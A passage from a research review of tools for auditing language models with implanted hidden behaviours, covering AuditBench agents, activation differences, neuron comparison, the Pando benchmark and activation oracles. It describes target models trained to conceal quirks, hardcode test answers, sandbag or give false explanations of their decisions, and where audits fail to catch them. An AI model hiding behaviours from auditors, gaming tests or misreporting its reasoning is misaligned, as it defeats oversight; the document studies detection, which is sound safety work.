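The two static tests can also disagree. A blog post, *nla verbalizations on auditbench llama 70b*, applied them to text from a natural language autoencoder. On the passages that the autoencoder reconstructed least accurately, the single-turn score was 0.40 for targets without concealment training, 0.31 after SFT and zero after KTO, but the strong-evidence score fell only from 0.177 to 0.082 under KTO. The text may have kept clues that a reader without the answer couldn't interpret, or the judge may have seen clues in vague text because it knew what to look for. Either way, the single-turn score dropped to zero with no agent involved, so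 agents' poor use of tools can't be the only reason white-box evidence fails on KTO targets. The post used five runs per target, and some of its scores are noisy.

Sheshadri and colleagues identify three reasons why agents fail to use evidence that a tool can provide.

The agent made too few calls to the plain user sampling tool. It typically made 5 to 10 and then went back to chatting, even when its instructions told it to use the tool often. The static evaluation takes 50 samples. If one sample in ten contains a clue, five calls have a 41% chance of producing at least one, and ten calls have a 65% chance. But one odd message is easy to dismiss. The chance of seeing at least two clues is 8% with five calls and 26% with ten. With 100 samples, seeing at least two is practically certain. The agent also used prefilling badly, often opening the target's answer with words that the target would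 probably have chosen anyway.

Extra tools sometimes hindered the agent. Steering a target towards honesty often made it admit to misalignment it didn't have. The agent treated the difference between the steered and normal answers as evidence and spent its budget on a false lead. Petri's summaries helped the agent find behaviours that develop over several turns, such as growing steadily peppier, but the agent relied on them so much that it missed behaviours it normally found by chatting. Its overall score hardly changed. On transcript-trained KTO targets, where most tools helped little, agents with an extra tool often did worse than the agent with none.

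On the target that hardcodes test answers, the SAE listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the answer. The agent pursued the wrong hypothesis. It asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never gave the target an impossible problem to see whether it would cheat. A judge who knows the behaviour can recognise the feature as a clue at once, but the agent has to think of hardcoding among all the things that could be wrong with a model that writes code.

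A fourth reason may be how the researchers measured the gap. For the SAE, the logit lens and the oracle, the static tests used output from one prompt, "What is your goal?", while the agent's versions returned output from 50 prompts. So the agent had to find the clue in far more text than the static reader did, and in the middle of an investigation. The volume of text alone could explain some of the gap for white-box tools. Giving the agent the one-prompt version would be a simple way to test this.

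A later tool shows a similar gap. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, on several hundred models with known implanted behaviours. A new target with the adapter attached tends to describe its own behaviour when asked. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 AuditBench targets (89%), while the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of its runs with the adapter. The figures measure different things, because a target counts towards the 89% even if only one of many descriptions is correct. The agent's difficulty is telling which descriptions are true. For AuditBench targets that don't deliberately underperform, 15.8% of the adapter's answers claimed that they do.

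### What a scaffold changes

To use prefilling with the plain tool, the agent has to think of a situation, write a user message and an opening for the answer, send them, read the result and start again. With the scaffolded tool, it can write a hint such as "explore attitudes to government" and ask for 100 samples. A second copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 then writes 100 combinations of system prompt, user message and opening. The target answers each in up to 128 tokens, and the agent gets the whole set back from one call.

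Plain and scaffolded prefilling give the agent the same underlying access, since an agent with the plain tool could in principle send the same 100 prompts one at a time and see the same answers. The scaffold therefore counts as a change of interface, because the agent could recover what it is missing without it. Comparing the two versions gives the cleanest evidence in AuditBench that interface matters. Adding plain prefilling did not improve on chat alone, while all three scaffolded tools scored above 50%.

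However, "interface" covers several changes at once. The most obvious is that a single call returns ten times as many samples as the agent usually collects in a whole audit. Patterns are also easier to see, because the 100 outputs arrive side by side instead of being spread over a long conversation.

The scaffold also saves the agent tokens. The 25,000-token limit covers what the agent writes, but not the auxiliary model's prompts. If a combination of system prompt, message and opening takes 80 tokens, writing 100 of them would use 8,000 tokens, or about a third of the limit. A hint to the auxiliary model uses almost none. So part of the scaffold's advantage may simply be that it lets the agent use more computation.

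The prompts are also better, because of the advice the researchers gave the auxiliary model rather than because that model is cleverer. They suggested techniques such as imitating a private scratchpad, or breaking off in the middle of a sentence about a hidden goal. The agent with the plain tool evidently lacked this expert knowledge or failed to apply it. Putting the same advice in the agent's own instructions might have produced much of the gain. AuditBench doesn't test the number of samples, the budget and the advice separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

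The researchers' rules may also have made the scaffold more valuable. They forbade the agent to write code or delegate work to other agents. A coding agent would normally deal with a tool that returns one sample at a time by writing a loop, but this agent depended on the researchers to build the loop for it.

### Better interface or better evidence?

Most of the considerable work on the white-box tools went into filtering. The agent had no way to follow up on anything it found with the SAE, the logit lens or the oracle. This is especially odd for the oracle, which is designed to answer questions. The tool sent it the same default question five times for each token, and the agent could not ask questions of its own.

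The filters could also remove relevant evidence. The SAE's coherence filter is instructed to reject features about the assistant's communication style and about model identity and capabilities. This makes sense for a list full of generic chatbot features, but several of the 14 behaviours, including flattery and growing pep, are communication styles. The filter might therefore have removed a feature that directly indicated one of them before the agent could see it.

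When a scaffolded black-box tool beats an SAE on AuditBench, the difference could come from the evidence or from the interface. Separating the two requires testing both black-box and white-box evidence, each with a rigid interface and with a flexible one that accepts hints and returns large batches. AuditBench includes three of these four conditions. It lacks a white-box tool that takes a hint, generates 100 relevant prompts and reports which features or oracle answers recur across them. Until someone tests such a tool, we can use the ranking to judge these particular implementations, but not interpretability as a source of evidence.

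Some gains clearly did come from evidence. The oracle's 14 successes on the model that opposes AI regulation can't be due to a convenient interface, since the oracle offered the agent no choices. It supplied information that the agent had failed to get by chatting. The agent could also get this information without access to the model's internals, because user sampling with a scaffold revealed the same behaviour every time. The case for white-box tools would be stronger if they had found a behaviour in AuditBench that the scaffolded tools missed, but Sheshadri and colleagues don't highlight one.

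The introspection adapter is another example of better evidence. Shenoy and colleagues report 59% for the agent with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool. The adapter's lead over scaffolded tools is uncertain, because the best of them reaches 58.0% in the revised AuditBench results. Its lead over white-box tools is more informative, because the adapter also requires access to the target's weights but gives the agent evidence as plain answers to questions, which the agent can repeat and vary. So the tool that best gave this agent information from inside the target is also one that a person could use without training.

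Giving auditing agents more material seems to do little. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes a test in which agents built on Petri received either a real codebase, to make their scenarios more realistic, or transcripts of the target's performance on related benchmarks. Across four pairs of auditor and target, neither resource had a consistent effect except on reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The study measured how often auditors elicited bad behaviour, not whether they identified a hidden behaviour. It also presented the transcripts very plainly, so the result may be another case of useful evidence in an unhelpful form.

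### An agent that works like a person

Sheshadri and colleagues designed the agent to "mirror how a thoughtful human investigator would operate". It kept notes, listed its suspicions and tested them in conversation. This is a sensible baseline, but the agent could only read data, not write programs to analyse it, which limits what we can learn from AuditBench about tools for automated auditors. The agent's difficulties with long SAE output are good evidence that an agent limited to reading needs filtered summaries, but weak evidence about agents that can analyse the output with programs.

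The target models all acquired their behaviours through narrow fine-tuning, which leaves traces in a model's activations that make the model unusually easy to interpret. That should have favoured the white-box tools, so their modest results are, if anything, more discouraging than they look. But real misalignment might involve richer internal structure than a quirk installed with a few thousand examples, and a tool could be better at detecting it. According to *Would this change your answer?*, it is unclear whether a tool's benefit on implanted behaviours carries over to ones that arise naturally.

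It is also uncertain how strongly some targets show their behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 Llama targets scored above the original model. They also released versions based on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened 13 of these before using them in an experiment. Only seven showed the stated behaviour clearly enough, compared with the unmodified Qwen3-14B, to pass a test fixed in advance. The main AuditBench results don't rely on the Qwen models, but if an audit of a target like the other six fails, the reason might be the target and not the tool.

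Finally, newer models have surpassed Claude Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that agents may need less scaffolding as they improve, and a stronger agent seems likely to avoid two of the failures they describe. It might keep sampling without being pushed, which would reduce the scaffolded tools' advantage over the plain ones. It might also recognize what a feature for competitive programming formats implied, which would make the SAE more useful. Both changes would alter the ranking of the thirteen toolsets, even if the tools stayed the same.

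## Activation differences, neurons and gradients as evidence for an agent

AuditBench's white-box tools all describe the target by itself. A list of active features covers everything the target is computing, most of which any chatbot would compute, so the agent has to work out which items are unusual. Other researchers have tried to identify the unusual items by calculation before the agent reads anything. One group subtracts the original model's activations from those of the fine-tuned model, another compares single neurons before and after fine-tuning, and a third measures how strongly each part of the input affects a decision. None of these methods needs people to label examples first.

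### Subtracting the original model

Anyone who implants a behaviour by fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so there are two versions to compare. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 passages of web text that had nothing to do with the implanted behaviour. At the middle layer, for each of the first five tokens, they subtracted one activation from the other and averaged over all the passages:

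δⱼ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original) at token j

Subtracting one model's activations from the other's cancels whatever the two models compute alike, and averaging the differences removes most of what depends on the particular text. This leaves a constant shift that fine-tuning added.

The researchers decoded the shift into tokens with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts the shift into a model that is completing a pattern of repeated words and records what the model predicts next. They also used the shift as a steering vector, at the greatest strength that kept the answers coherent, while the fine-tuned model answered 20 everyday requests.

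One target model acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. Patchscope translated the shift in its activations into tokens such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model mentioned a "cozy cat coffee". For a model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks" and "investments", and the same request produced a sales pitch for high-growth shares.

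An agent running on GPT-5 received the tokens, along with a steered and an unsteered answer to each request. It could then send a limited number of prompts to both models before describing what the fine-tuning had been for. Chat-only agents got ordinary answers to the same 20 requests and could also question both models. Another language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant the agent had found the general topic, and higher grades required details.

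| Agent | Prompts allowed | Targets graded 2 or higher | Targets graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The 33 targets had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six gave harmful advice, six played a word-guessing game and one expressed a love of cats. The chat-only agents did well on the guessing games, which were easy to detect from the models' replies, but across all 33 targets they did worse with 50 prompts than the other agent did with no prompts.

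The agents in AuditBench often had useful evidence and failed to use it, but this hardly happened in Minder and colleagues' experiments. The difference is more likely due to their evidence being short and concentrated than to GPT-5 being a stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5, which AuditBench used. When Minder and colleagues tried a weaker agent, its advantage over a chat-only version of itself was even larger. At the most informative of the five positions, between 20% and 80% of the top Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the type of target, so an agent didn't need much persistence or expertise to notice them.

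People can also read this evidence. The method subtracts raw activations, but the agent saw only words, and a person would probably have made the same guess from them. So the result supports giving agents evidence computed from activations, but it doesn't show that agents need their own format.

The evidence revealed the topic of the fine-tuning better than the resulting behaviour. For a model with false beliefs about baking cakes, the agent concluded that the fine-tuning concerned technical culinary instruction and scientific cooking terms, and scored 3. An auditor with that report would know to investigate cooking, but not which of the model's beliefs about baking were false.

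### The traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves

Minder and colleagues present their result largely as a warning about the targets. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its training loss by representing baking at every token, whatever the text is about. To check this, they took three fine-tuned models and replaced only the part of each activation that lay along the shift with the original model's value. The models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, but two of them became better at predicting ordinary web text, which suggests that the shift was a form of overfitting. The result for the third, a small Gemma model, was unclear because replacing its activations along almost any direction did some damage.

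Ordinary chat tuning, which covers many topics, left little or no readable trace. The traces of narrow training were strong enough to remain even when the researchers subtracted a version of the model from before its chat training. That difference also included all the effects of chat training, yet the agent's grades did not fall significantly.

Diluting the training data seemed to help. When the researchers added ordinary web text to 40,000 documents about a false fact, as few as 4,000 passages weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2. In the smallest Llama model, though, the dilution also weakened the false belief, so there was less for an agent to find.

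A fairer test would hold the strength of the behaviour constant. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, did this with 61 small models and three harmless quirks: false facts about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They trained each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training until the resulting models showed it about equally often. They had a language model try to identify the quirk from the output of an activation oracle or steered text, and they directly scored the logit lens and a variant of it.

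When the behaviour was held constant, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons using the oracle, the quirk became harder to find in two, became easier to find in two, and stayed about the same in four. This conflicts only partly with the earlier finding, because most of the clear comparisons used a different tool from those of Minder and colleagues, the steering results were too sparse to judge, and the logit-lens results tended to show less readable models after mixing. Still, a researcher can't assume that mixing in unrelated data makes a quirk harder to find.

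How a model acquired its quirk made a larger difference. Some of the least readable versions came from rewriting part of the preference data in the model's original post-training, which is closer to how an unintended quirk might arise. Distillation made quirks even harder to find. The researchers trained a fresh student model on the answers of a teacher model from a different family that already had the quirk. Using the oracle, the reader identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in students. The figure was 5.6% for students whose teacher had learned its quirk through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The student sees only answers in the teacher's normal style, never the odd documents or demonstrations that shaped the teacher, and Szablewski and colleagues suggest that this is why it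 lacks the marks that would reveal the quirk.

These models had only about a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones, but they are still a good reason to discount the 91% in the table above. That result partly reflects how obvious a mark the training left. In a real audit the mark will often be fainter, and an outside auditor may not have the original model, which the method needs. The method looks most useful for checking a fine-tuned version of a public model, since anyone can download the original.

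### Comparing neurons

Averaging the whole difference into one list of numbers can't show which parts of the model changed. Comparing neurons gives a finer picture. Each layer of a language model contains a block, called an MLP, with thousands of neurons. A neuron computes a single number a from the current activation, multiplies a fixed list of its own, w, by that number, and adds the result back:

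h → h + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

The sum resembles an SAE's, but the lists are part of the model, so nobody has to train a second network to find them. Fine-tuning adjusts neurons without moving them, so a researcher can compare neuron 2,760 of layer 28 directly with the same neuron in the original model. The features of two separately trained SAEs would not line up like this.

Most researchers had given up on neurons because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that it helps to look at what a neuron adds as well as what activates it. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron was active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about who wrote a Gospel. It added the token "John" in both cases, because the program is called John the Ripper. The existing automated description of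 the neuron covered only when it was active and did not mention John. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Arora, Wu and colleagues similarly found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as SAE features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions based on the results. Given a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

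Random text makes that an easy test, though, because even a label with errors like the ones Huang and colleagues found in GPT-2 could do well on it. A more impressive result is that a language model used the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

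The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons using three kinds of evidence: the passages that activate a neuron most, an automated description of it, and the tokens its output favours according to the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers. An agent can therefore start with a concept and look for neurons that represent it.

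The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained steering vectors. Their main advantage for an agent is probably that they need no labelled examples. If the agent begins to suspect something halfway through an audit, it can look for a relevant neuron at once, whereas training a classifier would mean collecting examples of a behaviour it hasn't yet confirmed.

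Shone and Dunlap looked for hidden behaviours by comparing each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. The models they tested had backdoors (behaviours that only a certain trigger brings out), had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, or had picked up preferences from apparently unrelated data. The comparison identified neurons behind the trained behaviour and helped an auditor discover what that behaviour was. They also found that fine-tuning mostly reuses functions neurons already had. If so, a description of a neuron based on the original model should remain useful after fine-tuning. That would be an advantage over the SAE feature in the Llama replication of the hidden-objective game, because that feature's apparent meaning changed with training.

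Narrow training may also have made these audits easier. Minder and colleagues found such clear traces in models that became broadly misaligned after training on harmful advice and in models that learned preferences from numbers, among other cases. Szablewski and colleagues' distilled models would be a harder test of neurons as evidence.

Comparing neurons can also correct a falsely reassuring result from black-box testing. Shone and Dunlap examined models that had gone through "unlearning", which is supposed to remove hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. The neurons suggested that most of the methods had hidden the knowledge without removing it, although an auditor who saw only the models' answers would conclude that it was gone.

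### Targets that give true, false or no explanations

An agent that does well with a white-box tool may not have needed it, because the target might have explained its behaviour if asked properly. *Pando*, by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, presents a benchmark designed to rule this out by controlling what the targets could say about themselves.

Each target is a separate copy of Gemma 2 2B, trained to make a yes-or-no decision from ten named facts, or fields. In one scenario it decides whether to violate a safety policy, and the fields include the level of oversight, whether logging is on, and an estimate of risk. Each copy is trained to follow its own hidden decision tree, which was drawn at random and uses between one and four fields. A tree might give the answer yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the risk estimate is above 70, and ignore the other seven fields.

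They trained a third of the 720 targets to give the true reasons for their decisions and a third to give no reasons. The remaining third confidently gave a false rule based on fields that the true rule ignored.

The auditor, GPT-5.1, had less freedom than an ordinary agent. It saw ten inputs with the target's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool on those inputs, and wrote the rule it thought the target was following. GPT-4.1 then used that rule to predict the target's decisions on 90 other inputs, and the score was the share it got right. Only the tool's output varied, so differences in how agents use their budgets could not affect the comparison.

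Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any tool can help:

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Acc is the best accuracy any reader could achieve with the evidence in brackets. D stands for the ten decisions, V for the target's explanation and W for the tool's output. I(Y; W | D, V, X) is how much the tool's output reveals about the target's answer Y on a new input X, beyond what D, V and X already reveal. If a truthful explanation already reveals the rule, this term is zero and no tool can add anything.

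The results followed that pattern. When targets explained themselves truthfully, an auditor that got them to complete "yes, because" or "no, because" predicted 81.8% of their decisions, more than it did with any white-box tool. When the explanations were false, the same approach predicted 73.1%, slightly less than the 75.0% the auditor predicted without seeing any explanation.

### Why gradients helped

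Only one family of white-box tools gave a consistent improvement. It is based on gradients, which measure how much an output would change if the input changed slightly. Let Δ be the target's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and let e be the list of numbers that represents one input token. A field's gradient score adds up the sensitivity of Δ to each of the field's tokens:

score = sum of ‖∂Δ/∂e‖ over the field's tokens

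If the target ignores a car's colour, a small change to the colour barely alters Δ, so colour gets a low score however prominently the prompt mentions it. Relevance patching (RelP) is a variant that uses different rules to pass the calculation back through the model.

The table covers targets that offered no explanation. Field F1 combines the share of fields in the auditor's rule that were correct with the share of true fields that the rule included. The last two columns come from 80 car-buying targets and show what a tool's scores depended on.

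| Tool output | Decisions predicted | Field F1 | Variance due to which field it was | Variance added by whether the rule used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7% | 78.4% | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 73.6% | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 62.1% | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| SAE features chosen by gradient | 74.9% | 63.2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| None | 75.0% | 61.6% | | |

The last two columns suggest why most of the tools failed. Nearly half of the variation in the logit lens's scores depended on which field it was scoring. The lens detected that the input mentioned a brand or a colour, which the auditor could already see, but revealed almost nothing about whether the rule used them. Zhong and colleagues call this a task signal, as opposed to a signal about the decision. With one version of the logit lens, colour even tended to score higher in targets whose rule did not use it.

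Rawness and readability don't explain which tools worked. Gradients and the logit lens can both give a number for each named field, in a table that a person could read as easily as a machine, but the gradient measures the field's influence on the decision, while the logit lens mostly measures its presence in the input. The SAE row is the closest thing here to a controlled comparison. That tool also started from gradients but used them to select labelled features, and the information about the rule was lost in the process, so rewording the labels for an agent would not have restored it. The researchers suspect that SAE features don't divide up the gradient well.

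The logit lens also behaved very differently in the activation-difference study than on Pando. In that study, it and Patchscope produced tokens that pointed to the training topic. The logit lens was applied there to the difference between two models' activations, which excludes whatever the models share, while on Pando it was applied to the target model alone. Subtracting the original model's activations would not necessarily have solved Pando, though. Training may well have changed the task of judging cars most in these targets, so the difference might have revealed the topic of cars but not which fields decide a purchase. Each calculation isolates particular information, which helps an auditor only if the audit lacks it.

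Accuracy improved modestly, by 4.7 points with RelP and 2.9 with plain gradients. The margins of error for plain gradients and no tool overlap, but every auditor saw the same targets and examples, so the comparison is more reliable than the separate margins imply. The gain in identifying fields was much larger, at 16.8 points for RelP. With only three examples instead of ten, RelP's lead in accuracy grew to about 10 points.

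An auditor can find the fields a rule uses and still predict its decisions poorly, because the rule also has thresholds. A tree that uses four fields has 15 tests and 16 endings. Ten examples can't reach all 16, so an auditor that knows which fields matter still has to guess part of the rule. With four fields, RelP raised field F1 from 34.0% to 56.7% but accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%.

Some of the gain was also available without looking inside the target. Zhong and colleagues wrote a program that generated 200,000 random decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten examples, and took a majority vote. It predicted 77.1% of decisions, almost as many as GPT-5.1 with gradients. For targets with false explanations, it scored 78.5% and RelP scored 78.7%. The program had an advantage because it was written with the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree. Even so, an agent that can write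 and run code might achieve much of the gain by analysing the same ten examples better. RelP was clearly better than the program at identifying the fields, with an F1 of 78.4% against 68.0%.

### Damage to the targets

The logit lens may also have done badly because of how the Pando targets were trained. *How to train your model organism* reports that the released models had lost some chat ability, scoring 86% of what the original model did, and that their written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original's. The researchers retrained 80 of them with DPO to follow the same rules. The logit lens's usefulness to the auditor improved most in the models whose general knowledge and chat quality recovered most. Across 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues, the logit lens's success correlated at 0.76 with scores on a test of general knowledge.

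These are correlations, and a small experiment in *Pando* only partly supports them. When Zhong and colleagues mixed web text into the training, the auditor predicted 82.8% of decisions with the logit lens and 78.4% with no tool. When they mixed in instruction-following data instead, the logit lens gave no benefit (81.9%, against 83.0% with no tool). If the pattern does hold, narrow training distorts these tests in both directions. It can leave traces of its topic that make the subtraction method look better, and it can damage the model in ways that make the logit lens look worse.

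### Seventy-eight attempts at a better auditor

Zhong and colleagues then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to improve the auditor on its own. It tried 78 versions in about 25 hours and used about $600 in API credits. People sent it 22 messages, none of which suggested a method. This is close to a direct test of what interpretability output an AI would design for another AI.

The starting version used plain gradients and the target's own explanations, and scored 78.0% on the development models. The final version scored 83.4%. Switching to RelP in the first five minutes added 0.8 points. Most of the other successful changes affected how the auditor used the evidence. One compared each field's values between "yes" and "no" decisions, and another had a program propose simple threshold rules for the auditor to consider. The coding agent also rewrote the prompt as a five-step procedure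 with checks, and gained 0.6 points by adding two lines that told the auditor to start simple.

Late in the search, the coding agent cut the display to the four highest-scoring fields for each example. No rule in the benchmark used more than four fields, so this change may suit Pando better than it would a real audit. The agent discarded more than 45 attempts, including ones that used SAE features, attention weights and hidden states (the activations themselves), and found no new source of evidence that beat gradients.

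Development scores tend to overstate the performance of a system that was tuned on them. In scenarios that the coding agent hadn't used, the final auditor predicted 80.6% of decisions, compared with 79.2% for RelP alone. With false explanations, it predicted 79.5%, compared with 78.7%. Both differences are within the margin of error. Field F1 rose somewhat more, by 3.0 and 1.9 points.

The coding agent ended up with short, ranked text and a few candidate rules to check, roughly what a designer would give a busy person. This was one search on one kind of puzzle, and GPT-5.1 could read activations only as printed numbers. But nothing in the search suggests that an auditor that reads text would benefit from more data or less readable data.

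### What an auditor has to know first

Gradients could isolate the decision in Pando because the researchers knew which decision to ask about. Δ compares "yes" with "no", and the prompt already divides the input into ten fields. An agent in AuditBench is given neither a comparison nor a set of fields. If it doesn't yet suspect that a target flatters people, it has no reason to measure what makes a flattering answer more likely than a frank one.

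An auditor can use activation differences without already suspecting a particular behavior, but it needs the original model, and the differences reveal a topic more readily than a rule. This suggests using activation differences and gradients at different stages. An agent could begin with activation differences, which might show that fine-tuning concerned AI regulation, and question the target until it gave two contrasting answers to the same prompt. The agent could then compute gradients on the difference between the answers' scores to see which words in the prompt led one to score higher. It would need tools that let it choose the prompts and the outputs to compare.

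## Activation oracles: a model trained to read activations and answer questions

Gradients and activation differences each give the auditor one fixed quantity to interpret. With an activation oracle, the auditor can ask questions about the activations and get answers in ordinary language. But the oracle is a language model, so it can write a plausible answer whether or not the activations support it.

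### Putting activations into a prompt

Karvonen and colleagues built each oracle from a copy of the target's original model plus an adapter, whose weights are the only ones that change in training. The oracle's prompt gives the number of the layer the activations came from, then a row of placeholder tokens (question marks), then the question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers take its activation h at each placeholder and add a rescaled version of the target's activation v:

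h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The double bars mean a vector's length. Dividing v by its own length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives it a size that the oracle's later layers can handle. The same oracle can therefore take activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations. The oracle never receives the original length of v, so this tool also discards some information.

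The training set had about a million examples of three types. In some, the target had a system prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answered questions about that prompt using activations from the conversation. Others were yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, which needed no labels, the oracle received activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after them. Training an oracle for Llama 3.3 70B took 90 hours of GPU time, which is little by the standards of the field.

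### The first audits

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles only on activations from the original models, then tested them on fine-tuned versions that concealed information. In the Taboo test, each of 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. In another test, a Llama model followed encoded instructions and kept them secret. The oracle recovered 59% of the instructions, compared with 52% for the best white-box method, though black-box prompting did better than either.

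The researchers also put the oracle into the auditing agent that Minder and colleagues had built around activation differences. It replaced Patchscope and steering, and answered one fixed question about the difference between the two models. Both versions of the agent averaged about 2 out of 5, the grade for finding the general topic. The older method needed about 100 trial runs to set the steering strength, while the oracle needed no tuning.

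The hardest test used models fine-tuned on facts about 100 fictional people. The oracle had to state Maria Silva's favourite food, for example, from the activations on "My name is Maria Silva". Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. These rates are well above those of untrained models, but an agent that relied on such answers would usually be wrong. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often guesses when it has little information, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty.

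### Vagueness, invention and text inversion

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tests the released Qwen3 oracles on problems unlike their training data. About half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. When the researchers pushed for specifics, the oracle made them up and stated them confidently. The oracle also gave the same few numbers whatever the problem when it was asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target model had written any of it.

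Correct answers can also be misleading. Suppose the target has just written something about modular arithmetic, and the oracle answers that the target is unsure about modular arithmetic. The oracle may have detected uncertainty, or it may have reconstructed the nearby words and paraphrased them, which Jakkli and colleagues call text inversion. Training encourages this, since more than half of the examples rewarded the oracle for predicting nearby text. An answer produced by text inversion adds nothing for an auditor who already has the transcript.

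One way to rule out text inversion is to take activations from identical text while varying the information given to the target. The researchers gave the target either a complete problem, such as one stating the length and width of a swimming pool, or a version without the dimensions. They took activations from neutral phrases that appeared in both solutions, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing. This is good evidence that the oracle was insensitive to the difference. It doesn't show that the oracle overlooked something in the activations, because they may not have represented the missing information as missing.

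The oracle did better at explaining why a target was about to abandon a line of reasoning. To test those explanations, the researchers edited the earlier reasoning so that the target backtracked for a different reason, while the tokens given to the oracle stayed the same. In one case, they changed how the target checked that 17 × 23 = 391, from using an algebraic identity to checking the last digit. The oracle's answer changed to match, but the phrase "units digit" came immediately before the tokens it received. In every other correct update, too, wording that indicated the new reason came immediately before those tokens.

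Text inversion can't explain some of the oracle's successes. When the researchers steered a target very slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it showed in the target's writing.

### Whose knowledge is in the answer?

An oracle is also a language model with its own general knowledge, so it may answer from that knowledge instead of the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using LatentQA, the method that activation oracles extend. On a benchmark of factual questions from earlier work, a LatentQA reader given the target's activations got 64% right, and so did an ordinary copy of the same Llama model given the input text and no activations. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to rebuild the text from the activations and gave an ordinary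 Llama only the rebuilt text. That Llama matched the LatentQA reader on most question types.

Separating the two sources requires facts that only one of the models has learned. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target on biographies of invented people with typical-sounding names and backgrounds. The reader, which had not seen the biographies, gave the right country 72% of the time, but it could have guessed many of these from the names. Accuracy fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the countries among the people, and to zero when they used made-up countries.

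They also tried the reverse, training the reader, but not the target, on the invented facts. A reader that reported only what was in the target would have scored zero, but this one scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the type of fact. Each type had at most ten possible values, so some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but even those guesses came from the reader's training, not from the target.

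Broader training seems to help somewhat. Karvonen and colleagues used a shuffled version of this test for their fictional people, so guessing from names can't explain their 14% and 35% results.

An auditor usually can't ensure that the target has information the oracle lacks, but it can ask the oracle the same question without activations. This check matters most on subjects the oracle already has information about. Jakkli and colleagues used Qwen3 oracles to look for facts that Qwen3 censors, such as those about Tiananmen Square. The oracles sometimes revealed more without the activations than with them, apparently because their training had weakened the censorship inherited from Qwen3.

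Removing the activations does not reveal every error of this kind. The oracles' developers point out, in a summary published by Anthropic, that a target might notice several clues about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle could draw that conclusion itself and attribute it to the target. Its report about the target would be false, even though the clues are in the activations and even if the user is Irish.

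### Oracles with inherited blind spots

The original tests gave oracles an advantage because each one had learned from a model that lacked the behaviour the auditor was looking for. In practice such a model may not exist, since some behaviours emerge during pretraining or develop over several later stages.

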